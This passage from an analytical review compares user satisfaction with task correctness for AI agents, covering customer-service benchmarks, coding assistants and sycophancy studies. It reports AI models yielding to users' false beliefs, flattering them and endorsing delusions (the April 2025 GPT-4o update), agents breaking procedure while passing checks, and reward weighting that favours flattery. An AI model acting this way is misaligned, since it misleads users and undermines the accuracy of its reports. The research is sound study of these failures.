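The participants may also sometimes have been right when the database check was wrong. Researchers have found errors in τ-bench's tasks, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release of τ²-bench includes at least 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. If a task's expected final state is wrong, a conversation can fail the check even though the agent did exactly what the customer wanted.

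### How realistic are the simulated customers?

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are easier to serve than people. The simulated customers give all the details at the start, stay polite and rarely push back when the agent makes a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

The difference can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries carry out retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded with 31% of the American participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded with them 60% of the time.

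Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of retail conversations in the original τ-bench, and critical errors in 12%. If the customer gives the wrong instruction, the agent can fail the task even though the conversation is pleasant, which weakens the link between success and satisfaction for a reason unrelated to the agent.

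To check whether their result depended on the simulator, Bodhwani and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-5.4 playing the customers. Of the conversations the shopper liked, 69.8% had failed, compared with 52.9% when Sonnet 4.5 played the same customers. The researchers conclude that satisfaction fails to track success with either simulator. But the overall failure rates were about 79% with GPT-5.4 and 68% with Sonnet 4.5. The shopper's satisfaction was therefore some indication of success in this comparison, since the conversations it liked had failed less often than the rest with both simulators.

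Unrealistic simulated customers therefore affect the success rates and probably the strength of the relationship between success and satisfaction. They are unlikely to be the main reason the relationship is weak, because Zhou and colleagues also found a weak relationship with real people. The evidence is less reassuring for PersonaCUABench. Two people rated some of the same results after seeing what had changed on the site, and each came within one point of the simulated user's rating only 65% of the time.

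### When the right answer is no

In τ-bench and τ²-bench, success means following the company's rules, even when the customer wants something else. Suppose a customer demands a refund that the airline does not allow. An agent that refuses completes the task but leaves the customer unhappy, while an agent that grants the refund pleases the customer but fails the task. A customer can therefore give a satisfied rating to a failed task without having missed anything.

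Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues could report that a policy had kept the agent from completing the task and that the agent had explained this clearly. The database check passed 81% of the conversations they reported this way, compared with 63.6% of all conversations. This explains some of the conversations that passed the check but that participants did not consider successful.

Refusals may also have affected GAUGE's results. The damaged versions produced more than half of the failures in the 150 conversations, and people gave those versions low ratings. The overall correlation was still slightly negative, so people must have rated the failures of the eight working versions higher than their successes, by roughly 0.7 points if the sample was spread evenly over the versions. This could have happened because agents bent the rules for insistent customers, or because the retail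 and airline tasks differed.

An agent can pass the database check without following the rules. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues (2026), who found that in between 27% and 78% of reported successes on τ-bench, the final records were right but the agent had broken procedure, for example by skipping a required check.

Evaluators could distinguish these problems by reporting results separately for requests that the policy allows and requests that it forbids. When a request is allowed, the customer and the company want the same change in the database, so a satisfied rating for a failed task usually means that the customer has not noticed the failure. When a request is forbidden, an agent that correctly refuses it may get a low rating, and a developer who selects agents by their ratings could end up with one that gives in too easily.

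## Coding assistants: passing tests, developer satisfaction and felt speed

Programmers can run the code an assistant has written, whereas customers often can't see whether an agent has changed the right order. Programmers also tend to know more about code than airline passengers know about fare rules. If satisfaction differs from correctness mainly because users miss errors, the two measures should agree better for coding assistants, and for some kinds of task they seem to. But running a program reveals only some of its faults, and developers also care about speed, readable code and being understood.

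### A live test with few ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied users of OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the chat window invited the user to rate it from 1 to 5 stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people. Users rated only 1,747 of the sessions, about 5%, and gave them an average of 4.07 stars.

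To make use of the other sessions, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features. These included the user's tone, the number of messages and whether anyone had pushed the code (uploaded it to the project's shared copy). They then estimated average satisfaction with each version of the agent as

estimated average = R + λ(U − L)

where R is the average actual rating, L is the average prediction for the rated sessions, U is the average prediction for the unrated ones, and λ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose R is 4.1, L is 4.0 and U is 3.8. The rated sessions seem to have gone better than the rest, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate falls to 4.0. A model that is equally generous to all sessions does no harm, because the formula uses only the difference between U and L. But the method assumes that people who give ratings resemble those who don't, and the raters had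 sent more messages.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. The table shows the change in satisfaction, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change to the agent | From ratings alone | With predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 replaced by GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
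| Agent shows the user a plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |

The paper's main text gives larger effects for the two model changes, 5.86% and −7.83%, than the table does, but the published intervals are centred on the table's figures. On a five-star scale, the model changes amount to roughly a quarter and a third of a star, and the plan added about an eighth.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects satisfaction more than the features built around it do. That may be true, but judging from the published intervals, neither change of model had a significantly larger effect than the plan.

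The intervals in the last column may also be too narrow. If predictions have a correlation of *r* with the actual ratings, this method can at best shrink an interval to about √(1 − r²) of its width. The model's correlation with ratings outside its training data was 0.29, which would make the intervals at most about 4% narrower, but they were about 40% narrower on average. One possible reason is that the researchers trained the model on the same rated sessions they used in the comparisons, which would have made its predictions look too accurate. From the ratings alone, we can be fairly confident only that users liked GPT-5 less than Claude Sonnet 4.

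### Higher benchmark scores, lower ratings

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compared. Users still preferred Claude overall, and in four of the seven kinds of task matched to those benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5's lead over Claude, with a minus sign where Claude did better.

| Task | Lead in users' ratings | Lead in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
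| Fixing automatic checks on new code | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Writing tests | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | 15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | 14.6% |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9% | 19.0% |

The researchers report a negative correlation of −0.18 between the two measures, but their published figures give about +0.30. With only seven pairs, neither value would establish much. Some kinds of task had as few as 35 ratings. Even if each model had 35, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, and only the first and last rows show a larger difference in ratings.

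Benchmark scores and user preferences agreed more closely for the two Claude models. Users preferred the newer one for all seven kinds of task, and it scored higher on four of the benchmarks and tied on one.

Users liked GPT-5 less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that many gave up on it early. Users sent it fewer messages (13.5 per session, against 19.2), and a smaller share of its sessions included a push (45%, against 61%). A language model that classified the sessions found fewer misunderstandings and less unfinished work with GPT-5, but it looked for these faults in users' messages, and people who leave early have less chance to complain. Waiting may also have lowered satisfaction, because the researchers had set GPT-5 to reason at length.

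### Requirements that no test covers

Some requirements for software are hard to turn into a test. A program can check that a password form accepts a password, but not that a hospital's system keeps patients' records safe in every way the law demands. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, studied 148 requirements of this kind, drawn from HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. (NFR stands for non-functional requirement.)

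Programmers used GitHub's Copilot to examine a medical-records system. Copilot had to assess how well the system met each requirement, give a reason and point to the relevant code. The programmers then rated their agreement with each part of its answer from 1 to 4. Two experts had prepared the reference answers. The researchers recruited 49 programmers and kept 34 conversations after removing careless responses.

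| Part of the answer | Users' agreement (1 to 4) | Accuracy score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| How well the system met the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reason | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

Users agreed with 91% to 94% of the answers. The first and last accuracy scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the assistant's answers that were right) with recall (the share of the right answers it found). The published precision and recall for code locations, 0.151 and 0.142, give an F1 of about 0.15 instead of 0.203, but both values are very low. The score for reasons measures how closely the assistant's text matched the experts', so a sound reason in different words could score lower.

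One requirement was about procedures for creating passwords. The assistant wrongly pointed to a file that resets passwords, and the participant strongly agreed. The file's name made the answer look plausible, and running the program would not have exposed the mistake.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then applied the PARADISE method to 32 of the conversations. Satisfaction fell with longer replies (a weight of −0.58) and with the number of turns in which the assistant supplied information (−0.49). It rose when the assistant took the initiative (0.42). The final formula did not include task success, and the researchers conclude that correctness did not drive satisfaction.

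That conclusion is too strong for 32 conversations. Task success was the last candidate to drop out of the regression (p = 0.134), and a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.48 or higher. The measure of success is also hard to interpret because it reached 1.80 in one conversation, although κ, the measure PARADISE normally uses, cannot exceed 1. The high ratings for wrong answers are stronger evidence than the regression.

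The researchers interpret the second weight as a dislike of information-dumping. However, the number of turns that supplied information correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so users may instead have disliked long conversations.

### Why longer coding conversations go worse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, also found lower satisfaction in longer conversations. They analysed 378 coding conversations from two public collections of chat logs. Bug-fixing was the main task in 12% to 15% of conversations with two to four turns, and in more than a quarter of those with five or six. Satisfaction was lowest for troubleshooting a configuration (2.69 out of 5) and highest for questions about databases (3.99).

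A DeepSeek model, not the users, produced these ratings, partly from signs such as thanks or complaints in the user's next message. Human reviewers agreed with its scores in about 87% of the cases they checked. The conversations involve much older models than the ones developers use now.

Long conversations are probably more a result of dissatisfaction than a cause of it. A developer can stop if the first program works but has to write again if it crashes. Longer conversations also give an assistant more chances to fail. The assistants in this study followed about 48% of instructions. If each instruction had the same independent chance of being followed, 77% of conversations with two instructions and 95% of those with four would include a failure, even if the assistant never got worse as the conversation went on. Shortening conversations would therefore help only if the assistant got more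 right at the start.

### Felt speed and measured speed

PARADISE counted the length of a call against a system and measured it with a clock. A developer's satisfaction may depend more on how long the work seemed to take. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that tests AI capabilities, had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks from open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. It found that AI's measured and perceived effects on speed can go in opposite directions.

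Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to METR (2026), the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, so they believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time. At these averages, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it but feel like 48.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think this slowdown had probably become a speedup by early 2026. Their paper, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

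They also think the new trial underestimated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers' expectations partly predicted the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

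The refusals are also evidence of satisfaction. People can prefer working with AI because it takes less effort, even if it saves no time. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. It is reasonable for developers to enjoy easier work, but employers may be wrong to treat that enjoyment as a measure of output.

Perceived speed can also mislead when it is accurate, because the value of the work may not rise as much as the speed. In an early 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

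Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on important work. With AI, that work takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten on charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher seems more than three times as fast. But if the charts matter little, the value of the week's work has barely risen.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could inspect public results from two of these respondents and concluded that both had overstated their gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

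Because developers were refusing to work without AI, METR has since compared one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is relative to using the older model, not to working without AI.

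Measuring only the developer's time also leaves out the time colleagues spend on the code. In data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding agents made programmers more productive, but that the changes took longer to review and needed revision more often. The person who rates the assistant may therefore feel the gain while someone else does part of the extra work.

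### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Many coding benchmarks do not include human review. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a program runs tests on each fix. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review fixes by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

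The reviewers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted. If they accepted 34% of a model's fixes, METR counted that as 34/68, or 50%. The models' average adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower than their average score on the automatic tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again.

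Some rejected fixes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, so the tests had passed incorrect code. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular solution, so they may fail another that is equally good.

METR also found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than that of Anthropic's models. This might help explain why OpenHands users preferred Claude Sonnet 4, although the five models METR studied did not include it. If so, the users were reacting to a real fault that the tests did not measure.

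Newer evaluations measure acceptability directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. In a comparison Anthropic published the next month, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. A low score on such a test can mean that the code is wrong, or that it works but would be hard to maintain.

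The research group Epoch AI also tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An employer would notice these faults, which would rarely lower a score based on an answer key.

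Epoch's grades are closer to the judgement of a demanding customer who has time to inspect the work than to satisfaction ratings from ordinary users. The 17-point gap therefore suggests that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in ways that matter to the people who need the results.

### Do expertise and checkable output help?

The OpenHands results hint that user ratings agree with benchmark scores more often when developers can easily check the output. Users preferred GPT-5 for writing tests, repairing automatic checks and fixing issues in existing code, and it also scored higher on all three benchmarks. In these tasks, a developer can often see at once whether something passes. Ratings and scores conflicted on three of the four more open-ended tasks. But the ratings were noisy, and the two Claude models did not follow the pattern. Users much preferred the newer one for repairing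 automatic checks, although it scored lower on that benchmark.

Across single sessions, ratings were only weakly correlated with pushing code, with a correlation of 0.12, or little more than 1% of the variance. Developers also push unfinished work, so a push is only a rough sign of success, and the link between ratings and correct code could be stronger or weaker.

Expertise seems to help when it fits the question and the expert takes time to check the work. The programmers who examined the medical-records system could read code, but they accepted most of the assistant's mistaken claims about what the law required and where the code complied. Maintainers reviewing changes to their own projects caught errors that automatic tests had missed. They were also looking for reasons to reject a change, whereas OpenHands users were rating work the agent had just finished, perhaps before trying it.

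A better test would follow the same code over time. Developers could rate an agent's work when the agent finishes and again after using the code for a week, while maintainers review it separately. Comparing both ratings with the maintainers' decisions would help show whether developers missed faults at first or have different priorities from maintainers.

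## Agreement and warmth: a controlled experiment and two ChatGPT updates

Most of the cases so far compared assistants that differed in many ways at once, so they could show that correctness and satisfaction diverge, but not that improving one worsens the other. Such a tradeoff is most likely when the correct answer is unwelcome, for example because the user is wrong or has written something bad. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users, flatters them or yields to them at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Several groups have deliberately made models more or less agreeable to see what changes. OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT's manner twice after complaints, once because it was too flattering and once because it was too cold.

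### One model with four sets of instructions

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. The baseline had no added instructions. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm the user's view first and raise any concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to defer to the user even when the user was wrong.

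| Test | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, neutral questions | 53.0% right | 54.3% right | 53.6% right | 53.6% right |
| Factual questions after repeated pushback | 81.9% right | 59.6% right | 44.7% right | 8.7% right |
| Accepting the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Siding with both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

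The last row shows how often the model told both people in a conflict that they were not to blame. It read about each conflict twice, once from each person's side.

The prompts changed how the model responded when a user kept supporting a wrong answer, but they did not make it less capable, since general knowledge was practically equal across versions. The 8.7% mostly shows that the strongly sycophantic version followed its instructions, which included backing down whenever the user objected. The baseline result is more informative because that version had no instruction to please anyone and still ended up wrong on 40% of the questions.

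The size of the effect also depends on how much pressure the user applies. In a milder test, the user only questioned the model's first answer. The strongly sycophantic version then made wrong changes in 15.4% of cases, and the objective version in 4.2%.

In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day working week the standard, with one of the versions. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. After adjusting for the topic and participants' initial views, Naveed and Fain estimated the gap at 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.90). The gap was larger for respect (0.78) and smaller for trust (0.52).

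Making the model more sycophantic than the baseline did not make people more satisfied. Both sycophantic versions scored slightly lower on satisfaction, although the differences were not significant. Judging from the published intervals, strong sycophancy could have raised satisfaction by about 0.2 points at most. One likely reason is that the baseline was already very agreeable. When users said they liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 90% for the strongly sycophantic version.

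Over much of the range, there was no sign of a tradeoff between accuracy and satisfaction. The baseline was right 51 percentage points more often under pressure than the strongly sycophantic version, and people liked it at least as much. Satisfaction fell only between the baseline and the objective version, which was right another 22 points more often under pressure.

In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the versions, which could not rewrite the text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being shown which version had given the feedback. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, emails revised with the objective version scored 0.03 points higher than those revised with the baseline (interval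 −0.13 to 0.18).

People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their emails, and the others added seven to nine. The extra words did not noticeably improve the emails, but the task left little room for improvement, since the emails were simple and 64% of participants described their English as advanced. These participants did not rate the assistant, so we don't know whether they liked frank feedback on their own writing.

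### Was it the disagreement or the manner?

The policy discussions had no answer key, so the low ratings show only that people disliked something about an assistant that was more accurate on another test.

Naveed and Fain changed the assistant's tone at the same time as its willingness to agree. The objective prompt called for direct, brief answers without unnecessary praise, and for comments on flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked. Respect fell more than satisfaction or trust, which might mean the tone was the main problem, but people can also find disagreement itself disrespectful.

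Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and warmth separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view. The assistant also either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. When the assistant praised people, moving towards their opinion made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust. When its tone was neutral, moving towards their opinion made it seem more authentic and raised their trust.

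A friendly assistant can therefore gain trust by keeping its own view, perhaps because praise and agreement together look like an attempt to win the user over. The result for the neutral assistant is more worrying, since people may not recognize sycophancy without flattery and may trust the assistant more because of it.

People also seem to want only so much approval. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people AI replies about conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical through neutral and supportive to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest somewhere in the middle of this range and fell towards both ends.

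Both experiments measured trust, and neither used questions with known answers. Their results make it less likely that the objective version lost approval simply because it was independent, but they can't show how satisfied people would be with a friendly assistant that corrected a factual mistake.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training an assistant on friendlier replies can lead it to give more wrong answers. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies more warmly without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

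The researchers tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions before and after training. They also added emotional remarks or false beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Question | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| On its own | 7.4 points |
| With a remark that the user is sad | 11.9 points |
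| With a false belief | 11 points |
| With a false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 points |

The abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. Without added remarks, the average increase on the four tests ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points, so the abstract's figures presumably describe some models under harder conditions.

The 7.4-point estimate comes from a logistic regression in which warmth training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, its odds of being wrong are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Warmth training would raise them to 0.38, an error rate of about 28%. With the same multiplier, a model that is wrong 5% of the time would be wrong 7.5% of the time. The increase in errors could therefore be smaller in percentage points for better models, although in the study the relative increase was largest on the tests where the original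 models made the fewest errors.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on a mathematics test, except that the smallest model scored lower on MMLU. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would probably have missed the problem.

The researchers also trained some models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from three points higher to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style, rather than the training itself, caused the increase in errors. Using the system prompt to instruct models to be warm also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

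The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is more cautious. Its title replaces "makes" with "can", and it adds that other methods of making a model warm might not have the same effect. It also extends the cold-training test from two models to three by including GPT-4o. The average increase in errors stayed at 7.43 points.

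Ibrahim and colleagues had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer, but did not ask how satisfied they were with them. The study therefore covers only the accuracy side of a possible tradeoff. Evidence about satisfaction has to come from other sources, such as the Chatbot Arena votes, where a positive tone tended to win.

### Did warmth or the training cause the errors?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued that much of the damage came from the training itself. They rebuilt the set of conversations on a larger scale and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original ChatGPT replies and one on warm rewrites. The next table shows how much each kind of training changed accuracy, averaged over the three models.

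| Test | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Both sets of models lost similar amounts of accuracy, so warmth added almost nothing to the loss. Shi and colleagues suggest that the conversations were too different from the test questions, and that the models lost some of their ability to answer short factual questions.

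This result seems to contradict the cold-training result, but the two studies differed in the amount of training data, model size and test format. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and all their models had roughly eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small models may lose more of their existing knowledge when trained further. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer freely. In the earlier study, warmth did little harm to scores on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, so the new tests may have missed an effect that appears only in free answers.

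The cold replies were also direct and concise, which might have improved accuracy, so they were not a neutral comparison. Researchers could settle the question by training larger models on neutral rewrites and letting them answer freely.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, for example direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. This reduced sycophancy slightly in all three models. On one test, the share of answers in which Llama did not simply side with the user rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. In a preliminary experiment with another model, they rewarded empathy directly during training, and the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest. So even their results do not show that developers can add warmth without making a model worse in other ways.

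### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The first of the two ChatGPT updates shows how a sycophantic model can pass both correctness tests and user tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and whether users like them, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the like and dislike buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

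Suppose, for example, that a user presents a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on likes, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and likes have a weight of 0.3, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.69. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes flattering replies more common.

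Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded positively.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

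The trial measured likes and dislikes, choices between two replies, and how much people used ChatGPT. A flattering reply can do well on all three. People may object only after seeing the same praise many times, or after seeing someone else's conversation in which the model encouraged a dangerous plan. The complaints were therefore also about satisfaction, but with the product over several days rather than with a single reply.

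The episode is good evidence that a model can do well in user tests and soon afterwards draw complaints from many users. Meta's experiment with Love reactions suggested a similar risk. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of accuracy on ordinary questions, so the episode does not show that the update made ChatGPT less accurate on them.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a release even if users in a trial liked the model. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also promised changes to training and system prompts, and acknowledged that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

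### GPT-5 and complaints about a colder manner

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and received the opposite complaint. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that users found GPT-5's answers shorter and less engaging. A day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o.

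On 15 August, OpenAI announced it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. According to Dataconomy, the changes were small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", and the company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* adds that Altman promised settings for adjusting the style. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that some users disliked the warmer version too.

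The complaints about GPT-5 are weak evidence that users prefer sycophancy. People complained that it was cold, but also that it was slow and that they could send fewer messages. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said that the system for choosing between models had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some users may also have missed a model they were used to. People who complain on Reddit are not representative of ChatGPT's users.

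OpenAI's response is more relevant to whether there is a tradeoff. If its tests were right, OpenAI made the model friendlier without making it more sycophantic. But a compliment such as "Good question" adds very little warmth, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had changed the style of whole replies.

### Sycophancy and coldness in late 2026

Newer models still have the problem. GPT-5.4-mini, which Naveed and Fain used, came out after both ChatGPT updates. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, and scored sycophancy separately from coldness.

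In one example, a team leader is frustrated because a colleague missed a deadline, and believes it was deliberate. An assistant that agrees without evidence is sycophantic, while one that says the delay proves nothing but ignores the team leader's frustration is cold. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says there is no proof of intent.

A language model played the users, who sent five messages in each conversation and pressed their point in realistic ways. A second model judged the results. With ordinary instructions, the eight models tested were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of conversations, but seven of them were cold in at most 5.5%. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first and, for four of the models, a prompt that required both accuracy and attention to the user's feelings. The table gives the results for two models.

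| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and feelings | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 1% |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy but made the models colder, as the objective prompt probably did in the experiment by Naveed and Fain. The combined prompt avoided nearly all of the coldness and still removed more than half of the sycophancy. Differences between models also suggest that the two faults can be separated. With ordinary instructions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6-Astra were sycophantic about equally often (26.2% and 27.4%), but Grok was cold in 26.4% of conversations and Astra in 0.9%.

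Pulipaka and colleagues designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and favoured the ones on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. They also tuned the combined prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Of the sycophantic failures they identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so tests that judge single replies, as many older sycophancy tests do, would miss most of them.

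### Is there a true tradeoff?

Much of the conflict between accuracy and approval seems to come from how assistants disagree. The objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment was curt as well as independent. People trusted a friendly assistant more when it kept its own view, and one prompt made four current models much less sycophantic than ordinary instructions did, without making them colder. Strong sycophancy also brought no gain in satisfaction over the baseline, so developers can reduce it to that level without making users less satisfied.

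A smaller tradeoff may remain. In all four models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested with the combined prompt, sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points more common than with the accuracy prompt. A better prompt might close the gap, or attention to a user's feelings might make a model somewhat more likely to give in. The warmth-training experiments don't resolve this, since researchers still disagree about how much of the damage came from warmth.

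No one has yet measured accuracy and satisfaction in the same conversations while varying agreement and tone separately. Researchers could ask people factual questions that they often get wrong, and have the assistant either stick to the right answer or give in to theirs, in a warm or plain tone. If people were as satisfied with a warm correction as with warm agreement, the problem would be how the assistant delivers corrections. If they still preferred agreement, accuracy and satisfaction would truly conflict, at least until people learned the right answer.

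Tone probably can't remove all the dissatisfaction. In another conversation from the *FIGS* study, a user anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. An assistant can be kind about the anxiety and offer to help present the real results, but it can't give the user what they asked for without being sycophantic. The user may well rate the refusal lower that day and feel differently once a colleague has checked the data.
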